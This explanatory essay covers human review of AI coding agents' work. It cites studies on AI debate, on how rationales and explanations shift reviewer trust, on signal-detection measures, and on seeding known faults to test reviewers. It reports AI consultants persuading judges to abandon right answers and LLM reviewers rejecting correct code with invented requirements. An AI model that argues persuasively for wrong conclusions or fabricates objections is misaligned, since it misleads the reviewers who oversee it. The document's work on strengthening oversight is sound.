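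People can often agree on what caused a failure. Starr and Storey describe a study in which 12 professional engineers diagnosed 27 real bugs and, for each bug, gave essentially the same explanation. The right place to make the repair is less settled. Jiang and colleagues examined 20 AI diagnoses that named none of the expected code, and found that four described the failure correctly but blamed a different point at which someone could have prevented it.

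The London failure has several such points. The company could schedule the job in UTC, have the other program write the closing record at midnight London time, or make the job wait until the record exists. Any of these would stop the failures, and each might be a different team's responsibility. Which team was at fault depends on what the teams had agreed. If the owners of the closing record had promised it by midnight London time, they broke that promise when the clocks changed. If nobody had specified a time zone, the teams need to fix their agreement, and it would be unfair to blame whichever program is easiest to change.

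The correct diagnosis clears the people who run the backups and lets the team write a better log message. If the job logged "closing record not found" instead of a database timeout, the next reviewer would have a reason to look for the record, whatever cause the agent described.

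## Asking for the case against the AI's answer

A reviewer who can't think of a second cause for the London failure can ask an AI system to argue that the backups are not to blame. The reply might mention the clocks, or at least a fact that the backups don't explain. But a language model can also argue against a correct diagnosis, and a reviewer who can't check the diagnosis may not be able to check that argument either.

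### Hard exam problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge AI answers to problems that few of them could solve themselves. The problems were science and mathematics questions from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics. Each judged answers from DeepSeek's R1 model to eight problems, four answered correctly and four incorrectly, and earned a bonus of 25 cents for every correct judgement.

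The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Three other groups each saw the answer with one of R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, or a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was right. The last group saw reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong, with up to 250 words for each side.

One of the paper's tables gives precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). Because half of the answers were wrong, these two figures give the false acceptance rate:

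false acceptance rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For the answer alone, that is 0.609 × 0.467 ÷ 0.533, or about 53%.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 points | 47.3% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 75% | 58% | 17 points | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points | 41.9% |
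| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 points | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 40.9% |

Another table in the paper reports the share of wrong answers accepted directly, and its figures differ from these by at most about a point.

The paper defines "false trust" as the share of *accepted* answers that were wrong. It was highest when people saw the answer alone, even though they accepted more wrong answers with a post-hoc explanation, because they also accepted more right ones. Based on the percentages, people who saw only the answer accepted about 49 wrong answers and 56 right ones, so nearly half of what they accepted was wrong. With a post-hoc explanation, they accepted about 56 wrong answers and 72 right ones, so a smaller share was wrong. Palod and colleagues suggest that participants knew too little to judge a bare answer, which fits, since pure guessing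 would give a false trust of 50%. The paper's introduction says that traces and post-hoc explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but by the paper's own measure they reduced it.

The abstract's wording is stronger than the data support. It describes traces and post-hoc explanations as "persuasive but not informative", and says that only arguments for and against the answer genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full trace were more likely to accept both right and wrong answers than people who saw both sides, but the difference between right and wrong answers was 21 points in both groups.

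The samples are also small, with fewer than 100 judgements of wrong answers in each condition (apparently 92 for the answer alone and 96 for each of the others in the table used here). Seeing both sides lowered false acceptance by about 6 points compared with the answer alone, but a rough 95% interval runs from an 8-point increase to a 21-point reduction. The true uncertainty is larger, because each person made about four of these judgements and half of the judgements concerned the same two wrong answers. Even the gap between the post-hoc explanation and the two-sided explanation, 11 judgements out of 96, could be due to chance.

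Among participants who said they couldn't solve a problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone, 56.7% with both sides and 58.9% with the trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, it was 80.0% with the answer alone and 61.5% with both sides. The second group made few judgements, but the drop is a reason not to push opposing arguments on reviewers who can already judge the work.

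An example from the paper shows how little an opposing case can offer. The problem is to evaluate an integral, and the AI's answer, π²/4 − 2, is right. The case against it describes how someone might misapply a symmetry rule, or might get −1 instead of 1 in one step, which would lead to π²/4 + 2. It includes no claim that either mistake occurred. The warning is unnecessary for a reader who can do that step and shows anyone else only that mistakes are possible. Evaluating the integral on a calculator would have given about 0.47, which matches the AI's answer and none of the other options.

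### Two advocates and a judge

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer that may be wrong. Consultancy resembles ordinary review of an agent's work, where the reviewer hears only the case for the change.

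Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with consultancy on 121 claims about COVID-19. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. In each session, a judge rated a claim true or false, spent three rounds reading arguments from GPT-4o and asking it questions, and then rated the claim again. GPT-4o could cite reference sources in both methods. Over 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage was 15 points among judges with mainstream views and 5 points among sceptics, though the smaller figure could be due to chance.

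The consultant argued for a randomly chosen side, so it sometimes agreed with the judge's first answer and sometimes didn't:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's position | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Consultants arguing for the wrong answer persuaded judges who had started with the right one to abandon it about half the time. Judges with mainstream views yielded more often than sceptics did. Overall, judges accepted about 84% of the right positions that consultants argued for and 63% of the wrong ones.

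Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar comparison on less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Claude Opus 4.5 argued every side, in three turns of up to 100 words. Of the study's 507 participants, 92 judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who faced a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

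These groups started ten points apart, so the debate group had more room to improve. Separating people by their first answer removes that problem:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Started wrong, ended right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Started right, ended wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate did better than consultancy because far fewer people who were already right changed their minds. It corrected mistaken people no more often. The pattern was the same in the COVID-19 study, where debate reduced the share of right answers that judges abandoned by two-fifths to roughly two-thirds, depending on their initial confidence. The two methods did not differ reliably in how many wrong answers judges corrected. So reviewers whose first judgement is sound may gain the most from hearing the other side.

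Both experiments made the consultant wrong about half the time, and most coding agents are right more often than that. Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time, and judges accept its right and wrong answers at the rates in the COVID-19 study. Out of 100 answers, consultancy would then produce about 75 correct verdicts and debate about 70. Debate would accept 6 wrong answers instead of 13, but reject 24 right ones instead of 13. Debate would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This is a rough estimate, because judges who knew the AI was usually right would probably defer to it more.

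In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to that situation. They gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and told them that the AI was right most of the time. Everyone could question an AI model, but half of the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers. The arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. The AI alone scored 75%. People who had read both arguments did better when the AI was wrong, without a matching loss when it was right, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so it needs repeating. Reading both arguments also made people's stated confidence a worse guide to whether they were right.

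Results are mixed when a second AI system acts as the judge. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate had little to add. In the COVID-19 study, by contrast, AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found no benefit on code and logic tasks when the critic had no advantage over the judge.

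### A good case against good work

Asking a model for objections can produce them even when nothing is wrong. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five language models correct and buggy solutions to more than 700 programming tasks. The models often rejected correct code, and they made more mistakes when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Asking for a fix may make a model more likely to find something to repair.

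*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found a similar imbalance in reviews of hardware designs. Twelve models rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Some objections misapplied the rules of the design language, and others invented requirements that weren't in the specification. The models differed widely, with Claude Haiku 5.5 rejecting under 2% of the correct designs and GPT-4.1 rejecting 59%.

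Jin and Chen propose checking the model's objection by running both the original code and the model's proposed fix against the same tests, including new ones based on the specification. If the original already does what the specification requires in the disputed case, the objection is wrong, however well the model argued it.

The order of the verdict and the reasoning in a reply also matters. In Mahmud's study, Gemma 4 declared a circuit correct and then explained that the circuit computed the opposite of what was specified. When prompted to trace the logic first and give the verdict last, three of the weaker reviewers gained 11 to 16 points of accuracy, mostly because they rejected correct work less often. Prompting them to trace the logic after the verdict didn't help.

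### When both sides miss the same thing

Two AI advocates can argue about the wrong question. In the London case, one might argue that the backups overload the database and the other that the database has plenty of capacity. If neither looks at the schedule, the reviewer will pick a winner without learning about the clocks.

More advocates don't necessarily solve this. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 AI agents unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw, even though some had been told to attack the claim. A single test showed that the flaw did not exist. Repeated answers from one model also add little. When Mahmud asked three models for five verdicts each on every design, each model's five verdicts all agreed at least 93% of the time, and taking the majority did not improve accuracy.

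A critic from a different developer might have different blind spots, but a test such as the run without backups is safer because its result doesn't depend on what either advocate thought of.

### Whether it is worth the reading

The two-sided explanations in the exam study could be twice as long as the one-sided ones. Sessions in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes, and Recchia's participants spent about seven minutes on each question. If the 6-point reduction in the exam study is real, it would save about eight minutes per change, assuming as before that 20% of diagnoses are wrong and each false acceptance wastes ten hours. A long debate about every pull request would use up that saving, but one objection with a way to test it takes much less reading.

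Asking for an objection makes sense when a reviewer has recorded a first judgement, still can't tell whether the work is right, and has no decisive test in mind. It makes more sense when wrongly accepting the work would have serious consequences. If the reviewer already knows an easy test that would settle the matter, running that test is better than reading an objection.

### Wording the request

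The prompt in the exam study asked why the answer "might be incorrect", and the reply about the integral listed things that might go wrong. A request for the London job could ask for more:

> According to the pull request, the new backups make the nightly job time out. Look for evidence against this in the code, logs and schedules. Cite a file and line or a log entry for each fact. Name one other cause that would produce the same failure and one test that would distinguish the two causes, with the result you expect under each. If you find no evidence against the claim, say so and list what you checked. Give your conclusion last.

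The reviewer should send this request in a new session, without the agent's full argument or the reviewer's own guess. The prompts in *Adversarial Review* (2026) similarly tell the reviewing model to cite specific lines and to say so if the change looks correct. A second prompt tells another model to flag any reported issue that isn't a real bug. Allowing the reviewing model to report no problems should reduce invented objections, though it won't eliminate them.

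Asking the AI only for questions to investigate is less promising. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions written by the AI, such as what a particular Lojban word means. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Experts thought that when the AI was wrong, each list contained at least one useful item, but that often fewer than half of the items were useful. The London request is therefore for one test and what each result would mean.

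*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a person questioning an AI system. In this model, a clarification from the AI can guide the person's next check, but only checks that the person carries out count as evidence. The claim also has to stay the same throughout, so if the agent retreats from "the backups cause the timeouts" to "the backups add to the load", the reviewer should treat that as a new claim.

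A check is useful only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI says. Inspecting a random sample can provide that. Suppose an agent reports that it has correctly updated 40 settings files, but 10 are wrong. A reviewer who opens five at random has about a 78% chance of finding a wrong one. If only one file is wrong, the chance falls to 12.5%. If the agent chooses the five files, the reviewer can't calculate the chance.

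A model's failure to find a problem is weak evidence that the work is right. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) found that models often failed to find an input that would break a faulty program, even with a correct solution to guide them. Current models are much better at this, but they can still look in the wrong place. The reviewer therefore asks the model to list what it checked. If the list for the London job includes the database's load records but not the times when other programs write to the database, the reviewer knows to check those times next.

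## Testing a review procedure with known errors

Most of the experiments described so far tested students, doctors or volunteers on somebody else's material, so their percentages may not hold for a particular team and its coding agent. A team can test whether rationales mislead its own reviewers by running a similar experiment on changes with known faults.

### Right and wrong changes, with and without reasons

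Suppose twelve reviewers each judge 32 changes, 16 right and 16 wrong. Everyone sees the ticket, the diff and the logs. For each change, six randomly chosen reviewers also see the agent's rationale. The team balances the draw so that each reviewer gets the rationale for eight right changes and eight wrong ones. Because every reviewer works in both conditions and every change is judged in both, an easy change or a careful reviewer can't explain a difference between the conditions. Zhu and colleagues tested their students in much the same way, mixing the two conditions and never showing anyone the same answer twice.

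Where the diagnosis matters, the team should add correct patches whose rationales give the wrong cause, such as the London pull request. Reviewers then judge the patch and the stated cause separately. Those who see no rationale have no stated cause to judge, so every reviewer also writes down what they think the cause is. If four of the six who read the description blame the backups, and none of the six who didn't read it do, the rationale has probably misled those four, even if all twelve approve the patch. Raees and Papangelis mention an earlier study by Morrison and colleagues that extended the usual measures of reliance to cover wrong explanations of right answers.

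The test should follow the team's normal order of work. Reviewers tend to over-rely on a rationale less when they record a verdict before reading it, so a test that requires this order will understate how much rationales mislead reviewers who normally read them first.

### Sensitivity and response bias

For each condition, the test produces a detection rate (the share of wrong changes that reviewers reject) and a false rejection rate (the share of right changes that they reject). Signal detection theory uses these rates to measure separately how well reviewers tell wrong changes from right ones and whether they lean toward accepting or rejecting. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. The theory assumes that each change causes a reviewer some doubt, that wrong changes cause more doubt on average, and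 that the reviewer rejects a change when the doubt passes a threshold. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average doubt about wrong changes and the average doubt about right ones. The criterion, *c*, measures response bias as the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those averages.

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

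Here z turns a rate into a normal score, its position on a bell curve in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

In the assertion experiment, programmers rejected 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the right ones. The normal scores for these rates are −0.03 and −0.64, so d′ is about 0.6 and *c* is about 0.33. A d′ of 0 would mean that they couldn't tell right assertions from wrong ones at all, and a positive *c* means that they leaned towards accepting. Even if they had leaned towards rejecting, with the same d′ they would have had to reject about 75% of the right assertions to catch 90% of the wrong ones.

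Now suppose the team tries two kinds of explanation on these programmers. The figures in the last two rows are invented:

| | Wrong work rejected | Right work rejected | d′ | *c* | Accuracy if 80% of work is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 49% | 26% | 0.6 | 0.33 | 69% |
| Explanation that only shifts the lean | 37% | 17% | 0.6 | 0.63 | 74% |
| Explanation that improves discrimination | 61% | 18% | 1.2 | 0.33 | 78% |

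Both explanations raise accuracy and prevent about the same number of wrongful rejections of correct work. But with the explanation that only makes reviewers more inclined to accept work, they miss 63% of the incorrect work, up from 51%.

Real experiments have found shifts like this. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had no AI, while others saw recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time. Recommendations made people readier to say that a theme was present. Recommendations alone lowered the criterion, *c*, by 0.19, and recommendations with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to the criterion. The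 criterion here measures readiness to report a theme, so the result doesn't show directly that people became readier to accept the AI's mistakes.

In the exam-problem experiment by Palod and colleagues, d′ was about 0.2 with the answer alone, 0.57 with the full reasoning trace and 0.54 with arguments for and against. Even the difference between 0.2 and 0.57 could be due to chance. The trace and the two-sided arguments differed mainly in response bias, with *c* at 0.42 for the trace and 0.19 for the arguments.

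The effect of explanations may not follow a general rule. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calculated both measures for 16 versions of AI explanations in four datasets and found no clear overall change in either. A team therefore has good reason to measure the effect of its own agent's rationales.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

When reviewers record a verdict before and after reading the rationale, the team can also measure how they change their minds. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures:

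- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both leave out cases where the person already agreed with the AI.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI's advice was wrong for half of the reviews. Some participants saw only the advice, and the others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

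| | Advice alone | With highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |

The researchers conclude that explanations reduced under-reliance without simply making people follow more advice, because self-reliance did not fall significantly. They also take the 71.9% self-reliance rate as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people who saw the advice alone switched to it 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong, so they mostly kept their first answers either way. The test was also too imprecise to rule out that the highlights only made people readier to switch. That should have lowered self-reliance by about nine points, which is within the margin of error.

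*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is more cautious about a similar result, warning against taking a gain in its overall measure of appropriate reliance as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. Explanations raised that measure by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

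A coding agent always recommends accepting its own change, so a reviewer who disagrees wants to reject it. Of the changes the reviewer first rejected, relative AI reliance covers the correct ones and relative self-reliance covers the wrong ones. Neither measure covers wrong changes that the reviewer first accepted, so the team should also report how many of those the reviewer catches after reading the rationale.

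### How many judgements are enough

A test that is too small can miss serious harm. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the detection rates in the two conditions and *p* is their average, the number of judgements of wrong changes needed in each condition is about

n = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a rise in detection from 50% to 70%, or a fall from 70% to 50%, the formula gives 93. A rise from 50% to 60% would take about 390, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

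The twelve reviewers in the example judge 16 wrong changes each, which gives 96 judgements in each condition. At ten minutes per change, the test takes 64 hours, or just over five hours per reviewer. Confirming a rise in sensitivity takes more judgements, because the team must also measure false rejections precisely. If detection rose from 50% to 70% while false rejections stayed at 26%, showing that d′ had risen would take about 200 judgements of wrong changes and 200 of right ones in each condition.

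These figures assume that the judgements are independent. They aren't when one person makes many of them, since a careless reviewer may miss most of the errors. If the team gave rationales to one group of reviewers and withheld them from another, it would have to multiply the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of wrong changes each reviewer judges and *r* is the correlation between two judgements by the same reviewer. With ten wrong changes each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The 93 judgements become about 177, or 18 reviewers in each group.

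Having every reviewer work in both conditions avoids most of this problem, because a careless reviewer lowers both detection rates. The team still needs a variety of changes. In the assertion experiment, how often programmers caught a wrong assertion depended heavily on the function, so the team would learn little about other changes from a test with only three or four. Kaufman and colleagues analysed their results with a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for differences between people and between items, and the team could do the same. In their pilot, people began to lose attention after ten items, so spreading the 32 changes over four sessions would be sensible.

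### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Half of the changes in this test are wrong, which is probably a far higher share than in live work. This makes the test efficient, but it may overstate how well reviewers catch errors. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target that was present in either 50% or 1% of trials. They missed 7% of the targets when targets were common and 30% when they were rare.

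Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report seeing one, but rarity had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in willingness to report, so the average shift may be too high.

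These were visual searches, for things like weapons in luggage, which differ from finding faults in code. But if the rarity of errors has the same effect in code review, reviewers will be more inclined to accept what they see in live work than in the test. In the assertion experiment, moving the criterion another half a unit in that direction would cut detection from 49% to 30%. The comparison between reviewers with and without rationales is still fair, but live reviews may catch a smaller share of errors than the test did.

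### Seeding errors in live work

To measure how well reviewers catch errors when errors are rare, a team can plant a few known errors among its ordinary changes. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. American screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

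Seeding may also improve detection of real errors. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of trials. Adding trials that always contained a T, with feedback afterwards, helped students find more of the Ts in the original trials. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every added trial contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking in a later version showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen more often. A team that seeds only missing null checks might therefore train its reviewers to look mainly for those.

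Other evidence is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. It is safer to use seeding to measure detection than to rely on it to improve detection. If seeding does make reviewers more alert, the measured detection rate will be higher than it would be without seeds.

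Caruso and colleagues found that rare targets shifted people's criterion further when they learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. The team can avoid this by giving feedback only on the seeded errors.

### Practical problems

**Keeping seeded faults out of production.** The safest method is to replay old changes in a copy of the repository that can't deploy anything. If the team seeds errors in live work, the merge system should block those changes however many people approve them, so that nobody has to remember to stop them. One person who isn't reviewing should keep a list of the seeded changes, close each one after its review, and check that nobody has copied its code or built another change on it. Coding agents should not have access to the seeded branches, because they might reuse the faulty code.

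**Realistic rationales.** The team can get realistic rationales by running the agent on old tickets, keeping the attempts that fail hidden tests, and using the descriptions the agent wrote for them. This is better than adding a bug to a good change and keeping the original description, which may contradict the diff and reveal the bug. It is also better than asking a model to defend a wrong change, because the argument may be more persuasive than the agent's usual ones. Kaufman and colleagues also took their wrong assertions from real model output. Three of the researchers checked every item, and they dropped three functions whose code was ambiguous. This method still leaves out mistakes that no test or person has caught.

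Reviewers should know that the team sometimes seeds errors, but not when or how many. If they know that exactly half of the changes are wrong, they can count the errors they have found and use the total to guess how many remain. Seeded errors should vary in type, size and apparent author, and the team should retire each one after use because reviewers may tell each other about it.

A reviewer's monthly score from a few planted errors is mostly noise. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors in the long run will catch five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time. In a team of twelve such reviewers, the chance that at least one does that badly in a given month is 86%. Some reviewers will also get harder errors than others. Airport screeners see a great many bags, so their scores are based on more data. A software team should use the results to judge its procedure, show each reviewer their own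 misses in private, and keep the scores out of performance reviews, where they would give reviewers a reason to reject anything that might be a planted error.

### Which results should change the procedure

The team should decide before the test how it will respond to each result. If rationales raise sensitivity and detection doesn't fall, the team should keep showing them to reviewers. If rationales lower sensitivity, reviewers should either give their verdict before reading the rationale or not see it at all.

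A shift in reviewers' lean toward accepting or rejecting changes is harder to judge, because whether it helps depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of wrong changes without rationales and 50% with them, while false rejections fall from 25% to 15%. Sensitivity is about the same in both conditions (0.93 and 1.04). If 20% of the agent's changes are wrong, then in every 100 changes the rationales lead reviewers to accept two more wrong ones and reject eight fewer right ones. Showing the rationales is worthwhile if a false acceptance does less than four times as much harm as a false rejection. If only 2% of the changes are wrong, the limit rises to 49 times. The team therefore needs to estimate how often its agent is wrong in live work, because the share of wrong changes in the test is artificial.

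With 96 judgements in each condition, a ten-point fall in detection could easily be due to chance. But asking reviewers to open the rationale later takes little effort and is easy to undo, so the team can choose the option that looks less harmful without waiting for statistical significance, and keep measuring with seeded errors.

Sensitivity may be low in both conditions, perhaps around the 0.6 of the assertion experiment. If so, changing how reviewers see the rationale won't fix much, and the team should rely more on running the code. A second reviewer might also help. Berger and colleagues calculated what would happen if a person and an AI judged each case separately and a second person, who had seen neither answer, settled disagreements. This arrangement would be 4.45 points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but almost 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It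 would suit agent-written code badly because the agent always favours its own change, so the second person would see only changes the first reviewer had rejected. A team worried about false acceptances should instead give the second reviewer a random sample of the changes the first one approved.

The team should repeat the test when it switches to a new model, using fresh mistakes by that model.
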